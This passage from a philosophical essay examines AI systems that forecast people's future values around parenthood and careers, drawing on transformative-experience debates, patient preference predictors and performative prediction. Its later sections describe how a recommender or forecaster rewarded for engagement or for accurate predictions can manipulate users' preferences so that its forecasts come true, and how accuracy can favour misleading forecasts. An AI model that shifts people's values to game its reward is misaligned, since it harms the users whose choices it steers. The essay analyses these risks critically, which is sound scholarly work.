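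Stating a probability instead of a verdict answers much of the worry about bare statistical evidence. Ross points out that an individual can believe that something is probably true and act on that belief, while a court must either hold someone responsible or not. At Cohen's rodeo, telling the spectators that 50.1 per cent of them had not paid would treat nobody unjustly. The organisers could also charge every spectator 50.1 per cent of the admission fee to recover the 501 fees they were owed, but the 499 honest spectators would then each pay about half as much again. Some American courts have similarly divided liability for a harmful drug among its manufacturers according to market share.

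The career website has the same problem if it tells women that 60 per cent of them come to prefer part-time work but still lists part-time jobs first for all of them. The figure would be accurate, but the 40 per cent who want full-time work would still get a worse list of jobs. The website could avoid this by letting each woman choose the hours she wants before it ranks the jobs.

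## Whether acting on predicted values overrides the person's own choice

Suppose an AI system gives the 31-year-old woman an accurate forecast of what she would value as a mother. She asked for it, and she knows which mothers it describes. She still has to decide how much it should count, if at all (step 6 of the argument in the first section). Some philosophers think she would be foolish to ignore it, while others think that by following it she would let other people make one of the most personal choices of her life.

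### The case for relying on predictions

In *Expecting the Unexpected*, Dougherty, Horowitz and Sliwa describe a fairground attraction called the Mystery Closet, which other philosophers sometimes call the mystery box. Inside, customers have an experience so rare that almost nobody has had it before going in, so a newcomer cannot know what it is like. But thousands of people have been in, all say they greatly valued it, and entry is free. The newcomer can reasonably expect to value it too, and should go in.

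When reports conflict, a newcomer has to be less sure, and her attitude to risk matters more. If half the people who try durian quite like it and the other half find it slightly nauseating, a cautious person may reasonably refuse it and an adventurous one try it.

Pettigrew's proposal is to treat one's own future values as an uncertain fact, like tomorrow's weather, and to learn about them from others. Pettigrew, in *Transformative experience and decision theory*, imagines a bet on a coin toss. Heads wins him a piece of toast with Vegemite, which he has never tasted, and tails costs him £1. He does not know what the toast is worth to him, so he lists the possibilities and uses other people's reactions to judge how likely each one is. Suppose, with invented figures, that half of people like him would pay £4 for the toast and half would pay £1 to avoid it. On average the toast is worth £1.50,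 and the bet is worth

0.5 × £1.50 − 0.5 × £1 = £0.25

If he doesn't mind the risk, he should accept it. The woman of 31 could do the same calculation with parents' reports, as Pettigrew does in the adoption example described earlier.

Paul finds it bizarre to make an important choice this way. She imagines Anne, who has always thought that a child would make her miserable, but who has one because the data show that it would best satisfy her preferences. Dougherty, Horowitz and Sliwa see nothing bizarre in this, because Anne changed her mind about what would make her happy after seeing evidence against her earlier belief.

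### Paul's objection

In correspondence that *Expecting the Unexpected* reports, Paul agrees that people can rationally rely on testimony when deciding about the closet or the durian. But she objects to relying on it for a choice such as parenthood.

1. A person chooses authentically only if she chooses from her own point of view, by assessing for herself what each life would be like.
2. Before a transformative experience, she cannot assess for herself what life after it would be like.
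3. Other people's reports cannot supply that assessment, because they describe how much others valued the life without conveying what it is like.
4. So if she decides by those reports, she hands the choice to other people.

In a passage that Pettigrew quotes, Paul warns that we would then face "a future determined by Big Data or Big Morality".

Dougherty, Horowitz and Sliwa reject premise 1 because they think choosing from one's own point of view can mean two things. A woman might imagine herself as a mother, or she might ask how well motherhood would satisfy her preferences. They think authenticity plausibly requires her to aim at satisfying her own preferences, which she can do with other people's help, but does not require her to imagine being a mother. Similarly, few people would call a man's choice to have a heart operation inauthentic because he could not imagine the recovery.

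Ordinary opinion may be closer to Paul's view. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes research by Oktar and Lombrozo in which people chose between two possible partners. One was the better match according to a method they were told to assume was accurate, while they got on better with the other in a way that was hard to explain. Participants strongly preferred the second partner, and in general they favoured intuition when they thought a choice involved authenticity. But getting on with someone is itself evidence about how a relationship will go, so the result does not show that people would ignore good evidence to stay authentic.

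Premise 2 is too strong for many people. A childless kindergarten teacher who loves looking after children, and doesn't much mind the unpleasant parts, has some basis for judging how he would value parenthood. The encyclopedia also records Amy Kind's argument that someone who can imagine babysitting can gradually work up to imagining parenthood. Paul doubts that imagination can do this much. In *Reply to Symposiasts* (2019), she gives the example of telling a veteran that you know what fighting in Vietnam was like because you have seen a film about it. The veteran would be right to object, but you would still know more than someone who hadn't seen the film.

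Premise 2 may also seem more plausible than it is because people can be ignorant in two ways. They may not know what an experience is like, or they may not know which of several experiences they will have. For example, someone may not know whether it will rain on her walk home but still know what both walks would be like. When a woman wonders whether she would have postnatal depression, part of her uncertainty is also about which experience she will have, and surveys can help her estimate how likely depression is.

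Premise 3 is true. Paul's example is a blind man who learns that green will be his favourite colour once he can see, but who still doesn't know what green looks like. Paul says that expert advice solves the problem of missing values, but that the remaining ignorance matters because these choices usually have drawbacks. The man may find it harder to get around after gaining his sight, and his wife and children may treat him differently. If he knew what his new life would be like, he could understand why he was willing to accept these drawbacks. Lacking that understanding is a real loss, but he would also lack it if he ignored the experts and refused the operation.

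Pettigrew's reply disputes step 4. Someone who follows her community's morality against her own convictions replaces her values with other people's, but someone who uses a survey to predict her own values is trying to find out about herself. Suppose that 70 per cent of a large sample of parents value parenthood highly, and she then learns that everyone in the sample has drastically different values from hers in every other part of life. She would stop relying on the figure, whereas someone who simply wanted to follow the majority would have no reason to stop.

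### When the experience changes a person's standards

Pettigrew's reply works best if the person choosing has a single set of values to discover. A transformative experience gives her new values, which is why the vampires' testimony in the first section did not settle the choice for someone still human. Paul compares that testimony with that of people who have had a frontal lobotomy, and supposes that they all seem content. Experts could then correctly predict that the next patient would be content too, but that would be no reason to have the operation, because the operation itself produces the contentment.

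A lobotomy is a poor comparison for parenthood, though. We discount lobotomy patients' contentment largely because the operation damaged their ability to judge their lives, while a mother can still describe what she gave up and say whether she thinks it was worth it. But she judges by the standards she has now, and the 31-year-old woman must still decide how much weight to give standards she doesn't yet hold.

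Pettigrew suggests that she give each set of values a weight. If w is the weight on her later values, then

value of a life = (1 − w) × value by her present standards + w × value by her later standards

Suppose a woman now rates life with a child at 4 and life without one at 7. As a mother she would rate life with a child at 9, but if she stayed childless her ratings would not change. Let w be the weight, between 0 and 1, given to the ratings she would have after choosing, with the rest given to her current ratings. Life with a child is then worth 4 + 5w and life without one is worth 7, so she should have a child only if w is greater than 0.6. Even if an AI system predicted the 9 perfectly, that prediction would not determine what w should be.

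Pettigrew doesn't say how much weight later values should get either. He considers giving them less weight the more they differ from present ones. A left-wing voter could then largely ignore the values of the right-winger she may become, which seems reasonable. But someone who decided against adopting a child only because a parent's values are far from his own would seem narrow-minded. Asking which values he would like to have wouldn't settle how much weight to give a parent's values, because his answer would also change. He may now approve of putting friends before family, but as a parent approve of putting family first.

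According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Paul objects that this method treats a person's future self as somebody else, whose interests she must balance against her own. The ratings may also not share a scale, for the reasons given in the section on whether people report their experiences reliably. If a mother's 9 corresponds to a 7 on the scale her younger self used, life with a child would be worth only 4 + 3w, and even a weight of w = 1 would not make it the better choice.

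### Choosing in order to discover

Paul suggests that the woman should ask whether she wants to discover who she would become as a mother, rather than how much she would enjoy being one. In Pettigrew's reconstruction, she still weighs her options in the usual way, but counts only the value of what each would reveal to her. She can already know how much she wants those discoveries.

A woman who decides to have a child chooses to rebuild herself and her life around the child without knowing the result, while a woman who decides against it chooses to remain the person she is, at least for now. In Paul's story, someone who stays human may accept that vampires are happier and still not want to exchange human concerns for a vampire's. Paul uses the same reasoning against people who tell childless women that they don't know what is best for themselves.

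The encyclopedia records two objections to choosing an experience for the sake of discovery. Someone who has a child to discover something about herself may fail to consider the child's interests. The desire for discovery also gives little help to a woman choosing between motherhood and a convent, since both would reveal a new self. The philosopher Agnes Callard adds that this desire provides no way to value one revelation above another, and a prison sentence would be revealing too.

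Paul says that people facing two transformative options must choose which kind of life to discover. But to prefer one kind to the other, the woman has to know something about each, and much of what she can know comes from people who have lived them. Paul herself thinks that an authentic choice is an informed one, and that we should listen if research can tell us what would make us happiest. So her alternative still relies on forecasts, and its only restriction is that the woman must not let a forecast of happiness settle the question.

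### What is up to the person

Richard Moran and Berislav Marušić make a different objection, about the attitude people take to their own futures. In *Authority and Estrangement* (2001), Moran discusses Sartre's example of a gambler who has resolved to stop. Back at the table, the gambler can treat his resolution as a psychological fact and wonder whether it is strong enough to stop him from gambling. But whether he gambles is up to him, and by trying to predict it he avoids deciding. In *Evidence and Agency* (2015), Marušić asks how people can sincerely promise something they know they may well fail to do, such as staying married for life. He answers that when an action is up to us, we should settle whether we will do it by considering our reasons, instead of predicting our behaviour as an observer would.

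A woman who hears that 70 per cent of mothers like her come to care less about their careers might similarly reply that she does not intend to. If she treats the 70 per cent as her fate, she overlooks her own part in the outcome. A forecast of what she will do may largely reflect what she has already decided. The Dutch study of births described earlier gives this some support, because stated intentions predicted births better than the best model built on population registers.

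The argument is weaker for values than for actions, because the woman can decide to go back to work after six months but cannot simply decide to find the work interesting. A forecast is also useful for things she can decide. A gambler who knows that most people in his position relapse can ask the casino to bar him, which makes his resolution more serious. The woman could likewise use the 70 per cent figure, by finding out what made other mothers lose interest and arranging her life differently.

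Callard's own account, in *Aspiration* (2018), concerns people who work towards values they do not yet grasp. The encyclopedia gives the example of someone who wants to become a wine connoisseur but at first has only a vague idea of what she is trying to appreciate. Callard says she acts on a proleptic reason, a provisional reason directed at something whose value she expects to understand better later. Callard thinks parenthood is often like this, because people may spend years thinking and learning about it before they have a child. A forecast that the aspiring connoisseur will love wine in five years describes the result but omits the work by which she makes that value her own.

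However, a forecast need not replace that work. The aspiring connoisseur could use other people's experience to find out which courses helped them and where most of them gave up. Some people also come to love being a parent without having aspired to it, including some who had a child by accident. Those who do aspire need some assurance that their goal is worth the effort, and the testimony of people who have reached it is one of the few sources. Still, someone who expects her tastes to change by themselves because a system has predicted it may never do the tasting needed to change them.

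Harman objects to the step from "I'll be glad I did it" to "so I should do it". In several of her examples, described in the first section, people can foresee that they will be glad whichever way they choose. The encyclopedia discusses parents deciding whether their deaf baby should have a cochlear implant. The same may be true of them, because they will probably come to love the person their child becomes with or without it.

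Predicted gladness can still be evidence, though it is of little use to the woman if 95 per cent of people are glad on both paths, as the abortion studies nearly found. If 95 per cent were glad on one path and 40 per cent on the other, she would want to know why. Perhaps many of the 60 per cent who were not glad were lonely, which she has reason to avoid by her present standards. Her reason for her choice would then be to avoid loneliness, and the survey would only have helped her find that reason.

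### Patients who can no longer choose

Similar arguments about autonomy arose over the patient preference predictor, the tool for unconscious patients described earlier. Some critics suggested that patients don't want such a tool, and Jardas, Wasserman and Wendler replied to them in 2022. In the largest survey they cite, 54 per cent of patients would want their family to see the tool's prediction if it made relatives' guesses more accurate. Another 18 per cent would want doctors to follow the prediction unless the family objected, and 7 per cent would want doctors to follow it even then. Only 15 per cent did not want anyone to use the tool.

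Stephen John objected that the tool relies on facts that the patient would not accept as reasons. His example is Jane, an elderly, observant Catholic who might regard her religion, but not her age, as a reason for choosing a treatment. The tool would use both. Jardas and colleagues answer that it uses her age only as evidence of what she would choose. They add that respect for autonomy concerns how the patient's own life goes, which includes whether she has a breathing tube but not her relatives' reasons for choosing it.

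Jardas and colleagues consider a patient called Tilquin, who was not proud of her birthplace and did not want anyone to consider it when making decisions for her. The tool has a 75 per cent chance of predicting the treatment she would want if her surrogate tells the technician where she was born, and a 55 per cent chance otherwise. Jardas and colleagues think her autonomy favours telling the technician, and that her surrogate must weigh her autonomy against her separate wish about how others decide for her.

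I doubt that preferences about how a decision is made can be separated so neatly from preferences about treatment. A woman who wants her sister to decide for her, even if the sister makes mistakes, is shaping her own life as much as a woman who refuses a ventilator. Mainz likewise treats preferences about the method as a matter of autonomy. Jardas and colleagues imagine a game show in which a couple win a million dollars if one spouse correctly guesses all the other's treatment choices. They expect most people to want the spouse to use whatever method works best. But the prize depends only on accuracy, so the example cannot show that patients care only about accuracy.

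A commentary, *Sovereignty, authenticity and the patient preference predictor*, accepts that autonomy does not rule out such tools altogether, but calls for restrictions and safeguards where using one might threaten autonomy. Developers have concentrated on accuracy. *Patient preference predictors revisited* describes a race towards ever more personalised tools, based on the hypothesis that more detailed data will bring predictions closer to what patients really want. Starke and Jox (2024), in *Potentially Perilous Preference Parrots*, deny that a digital twin of this kind respects the patient's autonomy. Daus (2025), in *Personalized patient preference predictors, being-towards-death and human autonomy*, criticises the claim that a personalised tool respects autonomy better because it predicts better.

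For a patient who cannot decide and has left no instructions about how others should, predicting her choice accurately still seems to me the best aim available. That defence depends on her being unable to decide. The woman of 31 can make her own decision, so predicting it perfectly would not give a system the right to make it for her.

### From informing to acting for someone

How strongly these arguments count against an AI system depends on what it does with its prediction. If it only informs the woman, for instance by telling her how mothers like her came to feel about their work, Paul's objection does not apply, because she still decides how much that matters. Moran and Marušić would object if the system told her that she was going to have a child, and Harman would object if it presented future gladness as a reason in itself, but a careful system could avoid doing either.

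A system that tells a woman "You should have a child" has gone beyond the data, because it has implicitly chosen how much weight to give her later values relative to her present ones. It could instead tell her that, given its forecast, having a child is the better choice only if she gives her later values more than 60 per cent of the weight. She could then disagree about the weight without disputing the forecast.

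Nudging means steering people towards an option while leaving them free to refuse it, as when an employer enrols staff in a pension unless they opt out. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein defend nudges that make people better off "as judged by themselves". According to the encyclopedia, Pettigrew objects that this test fails when the choice changes the person who judges. A woman nudged into motherhood may later approve of the nudge only because she became a mother. Farbod Akhlaghi argues that we have a moral duty not to interfere when people choose transformative experiences in order to discover who they will become. A chatbot that always put happy mothers' stories first would be nudging a woman who was deciding whether to have a child, even if every story were true, and she could not object to the order if she had not noticed it.

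Nearly all the arguments apply when a system acts on behalf of someone who can decide for herself, for example by booking fertility treatment because it predicts that she will be grateful. Most of them don't apply to an unconscious patient, who is not deciding, aspiring or discovering anything. Earlier and later values can still conflict, though. A person with dementia may now want treatment that she refused in writing ten years ago. A tool could predict what she would choose under either set of values, but doctors would still have to decide which to follow.

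Jardas and colleagues distinguish similar uses in hospitals. Doctors could offer the prediction to the family, provide it routinely, follow it unless the family objects, or follow it whatever the family says. Jardas and colleagues point out that the argument for involving families is an objection only to the last of these.

### A career chosen by forecast

Ines, a hypothetical 29-year-old, plays the viola in an orchestra. An AI system trained on the histories of thousands of musicians predicts that if she became an actuary, she would come to care about steady hours and well-defined problems, play only at weekends, and be glad she had changed careers. She now cares far more about music than about comfort, and an actuary's life does not appeal to her. She retrains anyway, solely because of the prediction. At 40 she is content, and every part of the prediction has come true.

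Nobody deceived or forced her, but she still seems to have lost self-authorship, which is a person's shaping of her own values and life by her own choices and reasons. At 40 she can explain what she likes about her work, but she acquired those reasons after making the choice. The values she had at 29 played no part in deciding what would replace them.

Her colleague Rosa receives the same forecast. She spends a month with an actuary, finds she enjoys the problems more than she expected, considers how much she would miss the orchestra, and then makes the same change. At 40 her life is just like Ines's. Unlike Ines, who relied on the forecast instead of looking into the change herself, Rosa used it to decide what to look into.

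A defender of Ines could say that people often enter a career because an uncle suggested it, and that few of them regret a loss of self-authorship. Ines may also have decided at 29, after thinking it over, that her later contentment mattered most. In that case she herself chose to give her later values all the weight, and it is hard to see what she lost.

The loss is clearer if she never considered how much weight to give the forecast. Suppose the system had predicted that she would be just as contented running a casino, which she despises at 29. Most people would turn down an uncle who suggested work they despised. If she would have followed the casino forecast anyway, her own values had no influence on her choice, even though the forecast she actually followed was right.

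## When advice changes who has the experience

Ines, the violist who became an actuary because of a forecast, will later be part of the data behind other people's forecasts. If hundreds of musicians follow the same advice, many of the actuaries in the system's next dataset will have become actuaries on its advice. They may like the work less than musicians who chose it unprompted. Advice about motherhood could similarly change which women become mothers, and therefore what mothers report in twenty years.

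*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) gave computer scientists a general theory of such cases. A performative prediction changes the outcomes it predicts because people act on it. For example, a bank that expects an applicant to default charges her more interest, which makes her more likely to default. A prediction can also prevent the outcome it predicts. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) gives the example of a forecast of illness that comes early enough for doctors to prevent the illness. A forecast that nobody hears or uses changes nothing, so the same paper goes too far in claiming that performative predictions occur whenever a model's prediction concerns people.

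### Stable and optimal models

Developers usually respond to a changing population by retraining the model on newer data. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) describes the result as a cycle in which developers train a model, its release changes the population, and they retrain it.

Perdomo and colleagues distinguish two goals that developers might have for this cycle. Here, error(A, B) is the error that model B makes on the population that results from using model A.

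- Model A is performatively stable if error(A, A) is no larger than error(A, B) for any other model B. Retraining would leave A as it is, because no other model fits A's own population better.
- Model A is performatively optimal if error(A, A) is no larger than error(B, B) for any other model B. No other model would be more accurate on the population that it created itself.

Developers can check the first condition against data they already have. The second is harder to check because, as *From Fairness to Infinity* (2024) points out, it is a claim about what would have happened if the developers had used a different model. Both conditions concern only the accuracy of predictions, so a model can meet either one while the people who follow it do badly.

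Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining leads to a stable model that is close to an optimal one if, among other conditions, small changes to the model cause only small changes in the population. When the conditions fail, retraining may never settle on a model. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) gives an example in which retraining settles on the model with the largest error.

Advice can easily break the condition about small changes. Suppose a system recommends parenthood whenever it predicts a gain. If the prediction falls from +0.01 to −0.01, the system reverses its advice to everybody, although the evidence has hardly changed.

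### When everyone follows the advice

In the earlier population of 100 people, half would gain 2 points from parenthood and half would lose 1. The 50 who chose to become parents gained 1.4 points on average. Suppose an AI system learns from those parents and tells the next 100 people, who are just like the first 100, that parenthood would raise their ratings by 1.4 points.

| | Parents | Their average gain | Total gain |
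|---|---|---|---|
| People choose for themselves | 50 | +1.4 | 70 |
| Everyone follows the advice | 100 | +0.5 | 50 |
| Only those who would gain have children | 50 | +2.0 | 100 |

If all 100 follow the advice, the average gain falls to 0.5. Developers retrain the system, and it now predicts 0.5. This is still above zero, so it recommends parenthood to everyone again. If nothing on record distinguishes the two halves, no other prediction would fit the new data better, so the model is stable.

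Half of the people who follow the advice lose a point, and the total gain is 20 points lower than when people chose for themselves. Without the advice, 40 of the 50 people who would lose by having children didn't have them because they were reluctant. The advice overrode that reluctance. The system could reach the total of 100 only if it could identify which people would lose. Until it can, it would do less harm by describing what happened to parents and letting people weigh that against their own reluctance.

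In practice the change would be gradual. If only a fifth of the people who would have stayed childless followed the advice, the parents' average would fall from 1.4 to 1.1. Developers seeing this might conclude that parenthood was becoming harder. If nearly everyone followed the advice, hardly any childless people would be left for comparison.

The advice could also swing back and forth. Suppose half the people would gain 1 point from having children and half would lose 2. If 40 of the first half and 10 of the second have children, the parents' average is +0.4, so the system recommends parenthood to everyone. Everyone follows the advice, the average falls to −0.5, and the retrained system advises against parenthood. If ten keen people then have children anyway and eight of them gain, their average is +0.4, so the system recommends parenthood to everyone again.

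### When a group stays away

Suppose instead that one answer on a form identifies 20 of the 50 people who would gain 2 points. The system has data on only three parents who gave that answer, and all three happened to have a bad time. It therefore predicts that the group would lose a point, and all 20 stay childless.

The next set of data contains no new parents from this group, so retraining cannot correct the mistake. The 20 people rate their lives at 6, as the system would have predicted for them without children. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) explains that a predictor is stable when the data that result from using it cannot show that another predictor would be better. Here, the people who could have provided that evidence took the system's advice and did not have children. They miss 40 points in total, though they may well be glad they took the advice.

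If the system made the opposite mistake and predicted that a group would gain from having children, its members would have children and report that they were worse off. Developers could then correct the prediction, though too late for those parents.

A few people who became parents despite a pessimistic forecast could also show that it was wrong. But they would probably be those with the most reason to expect parenthood to suit them, so their good results would show that the forecast was wrong for some of the group, but not how the rest would have fared.

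Real corrections would also take much longer than these examples suggest. If a woman hears a forecast at 31 about her values at 45, developers must wait 14 years to check it. Perdomo and colleagues assume that a given model produces the same population whenever developers use it, but over those 14 years, changes in working hours or the cost of childcare may alter what mothers value. Developers would struggle to separate those changes from the effects of their advice.

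### When a forecast changes the experience

A forecast can change what happens to a mother as well as who becomes one. A woman who expects to lose interest in her career may turn down a demanding project and then find her work less interesting. Her later values depend partly on which forecast she heard, so she no longer has a single Y1.

An example that Perdomo and colleagues give about a biased coin shows where this can lead. Put in terms of motherhood, with invented figures, suppose there are two equally large groups of mothers. If a system gives everyone a 50 per cent chance of coming to care less about her career, 60 per cent of the first group and 40 per cent of the second do so. Each extra percentage point in the forecast raises the share by a quarter of a point. For the first group,

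share who change = 60 + 0.25 × (forecast − 50)

A forecast of 60 per cent produces a share of 62.5 per cent. When developers raise the forecast to 62.5, the share rises to 63.1. With further retraining, the forecast and the share both settle at 63.3 per cent. By the same reasoning, both settle at 36.7 per cent for the second group.

That model is stable, but one that gave the groups figures of 70 and 30 per cent would have a slightly smaller squared error (0.230 compared with 0.232), even though the true shares would be only 65 and 35. The exaggerated figures would make the women within each group more alike, and therefore easier to predict. Developers who cared only about accuracy would have a reason to mislead the women.

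The quarter-point effect is invented, and the real effect could have the opposite sign. For example, a mother who was promised a large rise in happiness might find an ordinary year disappointing.

### When a system changes preferences directly

Recommender systems, which choose the posts or videos a person sees, can change that person's preferences before they have an experience such as having a child or changing jobs. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, argue that training a recommender to keep people engaged over a long period rewards it for moving their tastes towards whatever is easiest to satisfy. In their simulation, such a recommender drove users' preferences towards a single point. One trained only to satisfy users' current wishes did the same to a lesser degree.

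The users were simulated, and Carroll and colleagues wrote in 2022 that nobody had yet measured how much harmful influence of this kind occurs in practice. Still, the argument also applies to forecasts of values. If developers reward a system when its predictions about a person come true, it can earn the reward by changing that person. Suppose a chatbot tells the 31-year-old woman that she would come to care most about family life, then keeps showing her stories about it. She may come to agree partly because of the stories.

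It is hard to say what developers should reward instead. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Bob, who dislikes conspiracy theories but would want to see them if he became a believer. He rates the first one the system shows him at −100 and later ones at +100, because by then he believes them. A system that maximises the sum of his ratings will therefore turn him into a believer.

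Judging everything by a person's original preferences prevents this but can hold the person back. Carroll and colleagues imagine a therapy chatbot that has learned the preferences of Charlie, who currently approves of his own unhealthy ways of thinking. The chatbot would encourage those ways of thinking, even if Charlie would otherwise have come to question them.

Another of their characters, Derek, is the reverse of Ines. His greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would dislike the life once he had it. An assistant that motivated him would serve his present values but work against his later ones.

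Carroll and colleagues compared eight rules for deciding which preferences should count. Every rule either rewarded some influence that seems undesirable or was so cautious that doing nothing was often the only acceptable choice. They also note that the same numbers can describe a case where the influence seems welcome. Ratings alone therefore cannot always show whether a system is helping someone grow or manipulating her.

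### Whether people act on AI advice

Both loops above assumed that everyone follows the advice. The best evidence on whether people follow personal advice comes from *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025), in which 2,302 people in Britain talked to GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Most discussed their health, career or relationships, while a control group discussed hobbies and interests. Two to three weeks later, 75.6 per cent of the people who had discussed a personal problem said they had followed the chatbot's advice. For those who had discussed careers, the figure was about 65 per cent. People followed high-stakes advice about as often as trivial advice.

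The control group makes these figures less striking, because 59.5 per cent of its members also said they had followed advice from their chat. Everyone in the experiment had a conversation, so it cannot show how many people would have done the same things without one. The advice also produced no lasting improvement in well-being. Those who discussed personal problems felt slightly worse than the control group immediately afterwards, and by the follow-up the two groups' well-being had changed by about the same amount.

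A more recent experiment found no clear effect on behaviour. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026) entered participants in a lottery for £97 and asked how much of the prize they would give to a malaria charity if they won. Some first discussed the decision with ChatGPT-5.5, some with another participant, and some with nobody. On average, they said they would give £25.80, £28.30 and £30.40 respectively, and the differences were not statistically significant. Participants nevertheless rated the AI as much more trustworthy and convincing than the human advisers.

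The AI may still have had some influence, since the figures are compatible with it lowering donations by about £10 or raising them by about £1. Maier and colleagues suggest that human and AI advisers had similar effects because both recommended about £36 when they named a sum. That explains the similarity, but not why neither group gave more than people who had no advice, since £36 was more than any group gave on average.

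The two experiments' results may differ because they measured different things. Luettgau's participants reported their own behaviour, and some may have misremembered it or wanted to seem cooperative. Maier's participants made one decision with real money at stake, and most already had a preference that strongly predicted what they gave. A conversation about a career also leaves more room for small, easy suggestions, such as updating a CV.

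People can also follow advice without changing what they do, if the adviser agrees with what they were already inclined to do. In Maier's experiment, 87 per cent of the AI advisers endorsed the participant's inclination, compared with 47 per cent of the human advisers. This matters for the first loop because only advice that changes decisions changes who becomes a parent. If chatbots mostly encourage keen women and reassure reluctant ones, parents will remain as self-selected as before. Their average of 1.4 will not fall, and it will still mislead anyone who is reluctant.

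Repeated use may increase a chatbot's influence. In *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), 992 people talked to a chatbot about relationships on five consecutive days, and said they were slightly more willing to take its advice each day. People were initially less willing to take advice from chatbots set up to personalise their replies, whereas in Luettgau's experiment personal information raised the share who followed the advice from 73.6 to 77.7 per cent. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that people may resent a chatbot that seems to know them too soon. The results may also differ because Akbulut's team asked about advice on the day people received it, while Luettgau's team asked weeks later.

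In two of the three groups, people became less comfortable asking friends, acquaintances and experts for advice. If that lasted, a woman would be less likely to hear from the people who could tell her that a forecast was wrong.

Experiments assign people a topic or a task, but *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) studied what people chose to ask. The researchers used AI to classify 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude from one week in December 2025. They looked for three kinds of conversation: those that might distort a user's beliefs, those in which a user handed value judgements to the chatbot, and those in which a user handed it personal decisions. Severe cases of each kind occurred in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. About 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle showed at least a moderate risk of one of the three.

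Some users sent messages that Claude had written for them and later regretted it, saying the words weren't really theirs. Signs that users had acted against their own values appeared in about 270 of the 1.5 million conversations (0.018 per cent). The true number is probably higher, because people who regret an action may never go back to tell the chatbot.

People don't necessarily act on good advice, either. *When AI Gives Advice* (Kumar, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that people with experience of giving advice preferred replies from GPT-4o and GPT-5 to the most popular replies on a Reddit forum about self-discipline. But nobody recorded what the people who had asked for help went on to do.

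None of these studies reports who then had a child, emigrated or changed career. The closest evidence is Levitt's experiment, in which a coin toss raised the share of people making an important change by about 11 percentage points. A coin toss gives no information about the choice, so the result shows that undecided people can be influenced, but not how much a forecast would influence them.

### Recording, following up and randomising

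To detect the first loop, a developer would need to record what the system told each person and what that person intended to do beforehand. Recording only who received advice would not be enough, because everyone in that loop received it. If people's earlier intentions matched what they would have done unprompted, the developer could see from the records that the keen parents gained 1.4 points on average and the reluctant ones lost 0.4, a difference that can't be seen in the overall average of 0.5.

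Such records would have to link a woman's private intentions to her life over the following decades. A leak could expose plans for a pregnancy to her employer or her family, so she should be able to refuse the follow-up and still get the advice. Privacy restrictions limited Sharma and colleagues to analysing single conversations, and the same restrictions would prevent a developer from learning what became of the woman.

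Following up people who decided against the experience would show how their lives went without it, which any estimate of Y1 minus Y0 requires. Follow-up alone would not correct the second loop, because the 20 people who wrongly stayed childless would keep rating their lives at 6, and no questionnaire could show that they would have reached 8 with children. It would help more if some of them later changed their minds and had children.

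Repeated questions about a decision not to have children could be painful for someone who has since wanted a child and been unable to have one. Letting participants leave protects them, but the study may then lose the people whose decisions turned out worst. Luettgau's team kept about 95 per cent of participants for two to three weeks, but that is weak evidence of who would still reply after 20 years.

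Researchers can learn more by randomising the information people receive, which also leaves the choice with them. For instance, a system could show some women the parents' accounts it would normally select, and show others accounts drawn at random. Any later difference in values between the groups would be an effect of the selection. Carroll and colleagues propose a similar check for recommenders, which compares a system's effect on preferences with the effect of choosing items at random.

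Estimating the effect of having a child in this way would be much harder. Suppose one version raises the share of women who have a child by 2 percentage points, and having a child changes life satisfaction by 1 point. The two groups' averages would then differ by 0.02 points. If answers have a standard deviation of 2 points, researchers would need about 157,000 women in each group for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. They would need about 5,200 in each group if the information affected decisions as much as Levitt's coin did. The design works best when the information changes the most decisions, which is also when randomising it is hardest to justify. The complier formula would also give the wrong answer if the information changed how women experienced motherhood as well as whether they chose it.

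Researchers could not ethically give anyone a false forecast or withhold a warning they had good reason to believe. Luettgau and colleagues did not vary how serious their participants' problems were or how much was at stake in the advice, and wrote that doing so would be ethically very challenging. Randomly assigning women to one of two accurate presentations is easier to defend when nobody knows which is more helpful and the women have agreed to take part.

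The second loop is such a case, because the system's prediction rests on three parents. The system could tell some members of the group that those three fared badly, and tell others only that it has too little evidence for a forecast. Both statements would be true. If some of the people told the second statement had children and did well, their reports would begin to correct the mistake. But researchers should not urge anyone to become a parent to fill a gap in the data, since the child would have to live with the result and could not have agreed to it.
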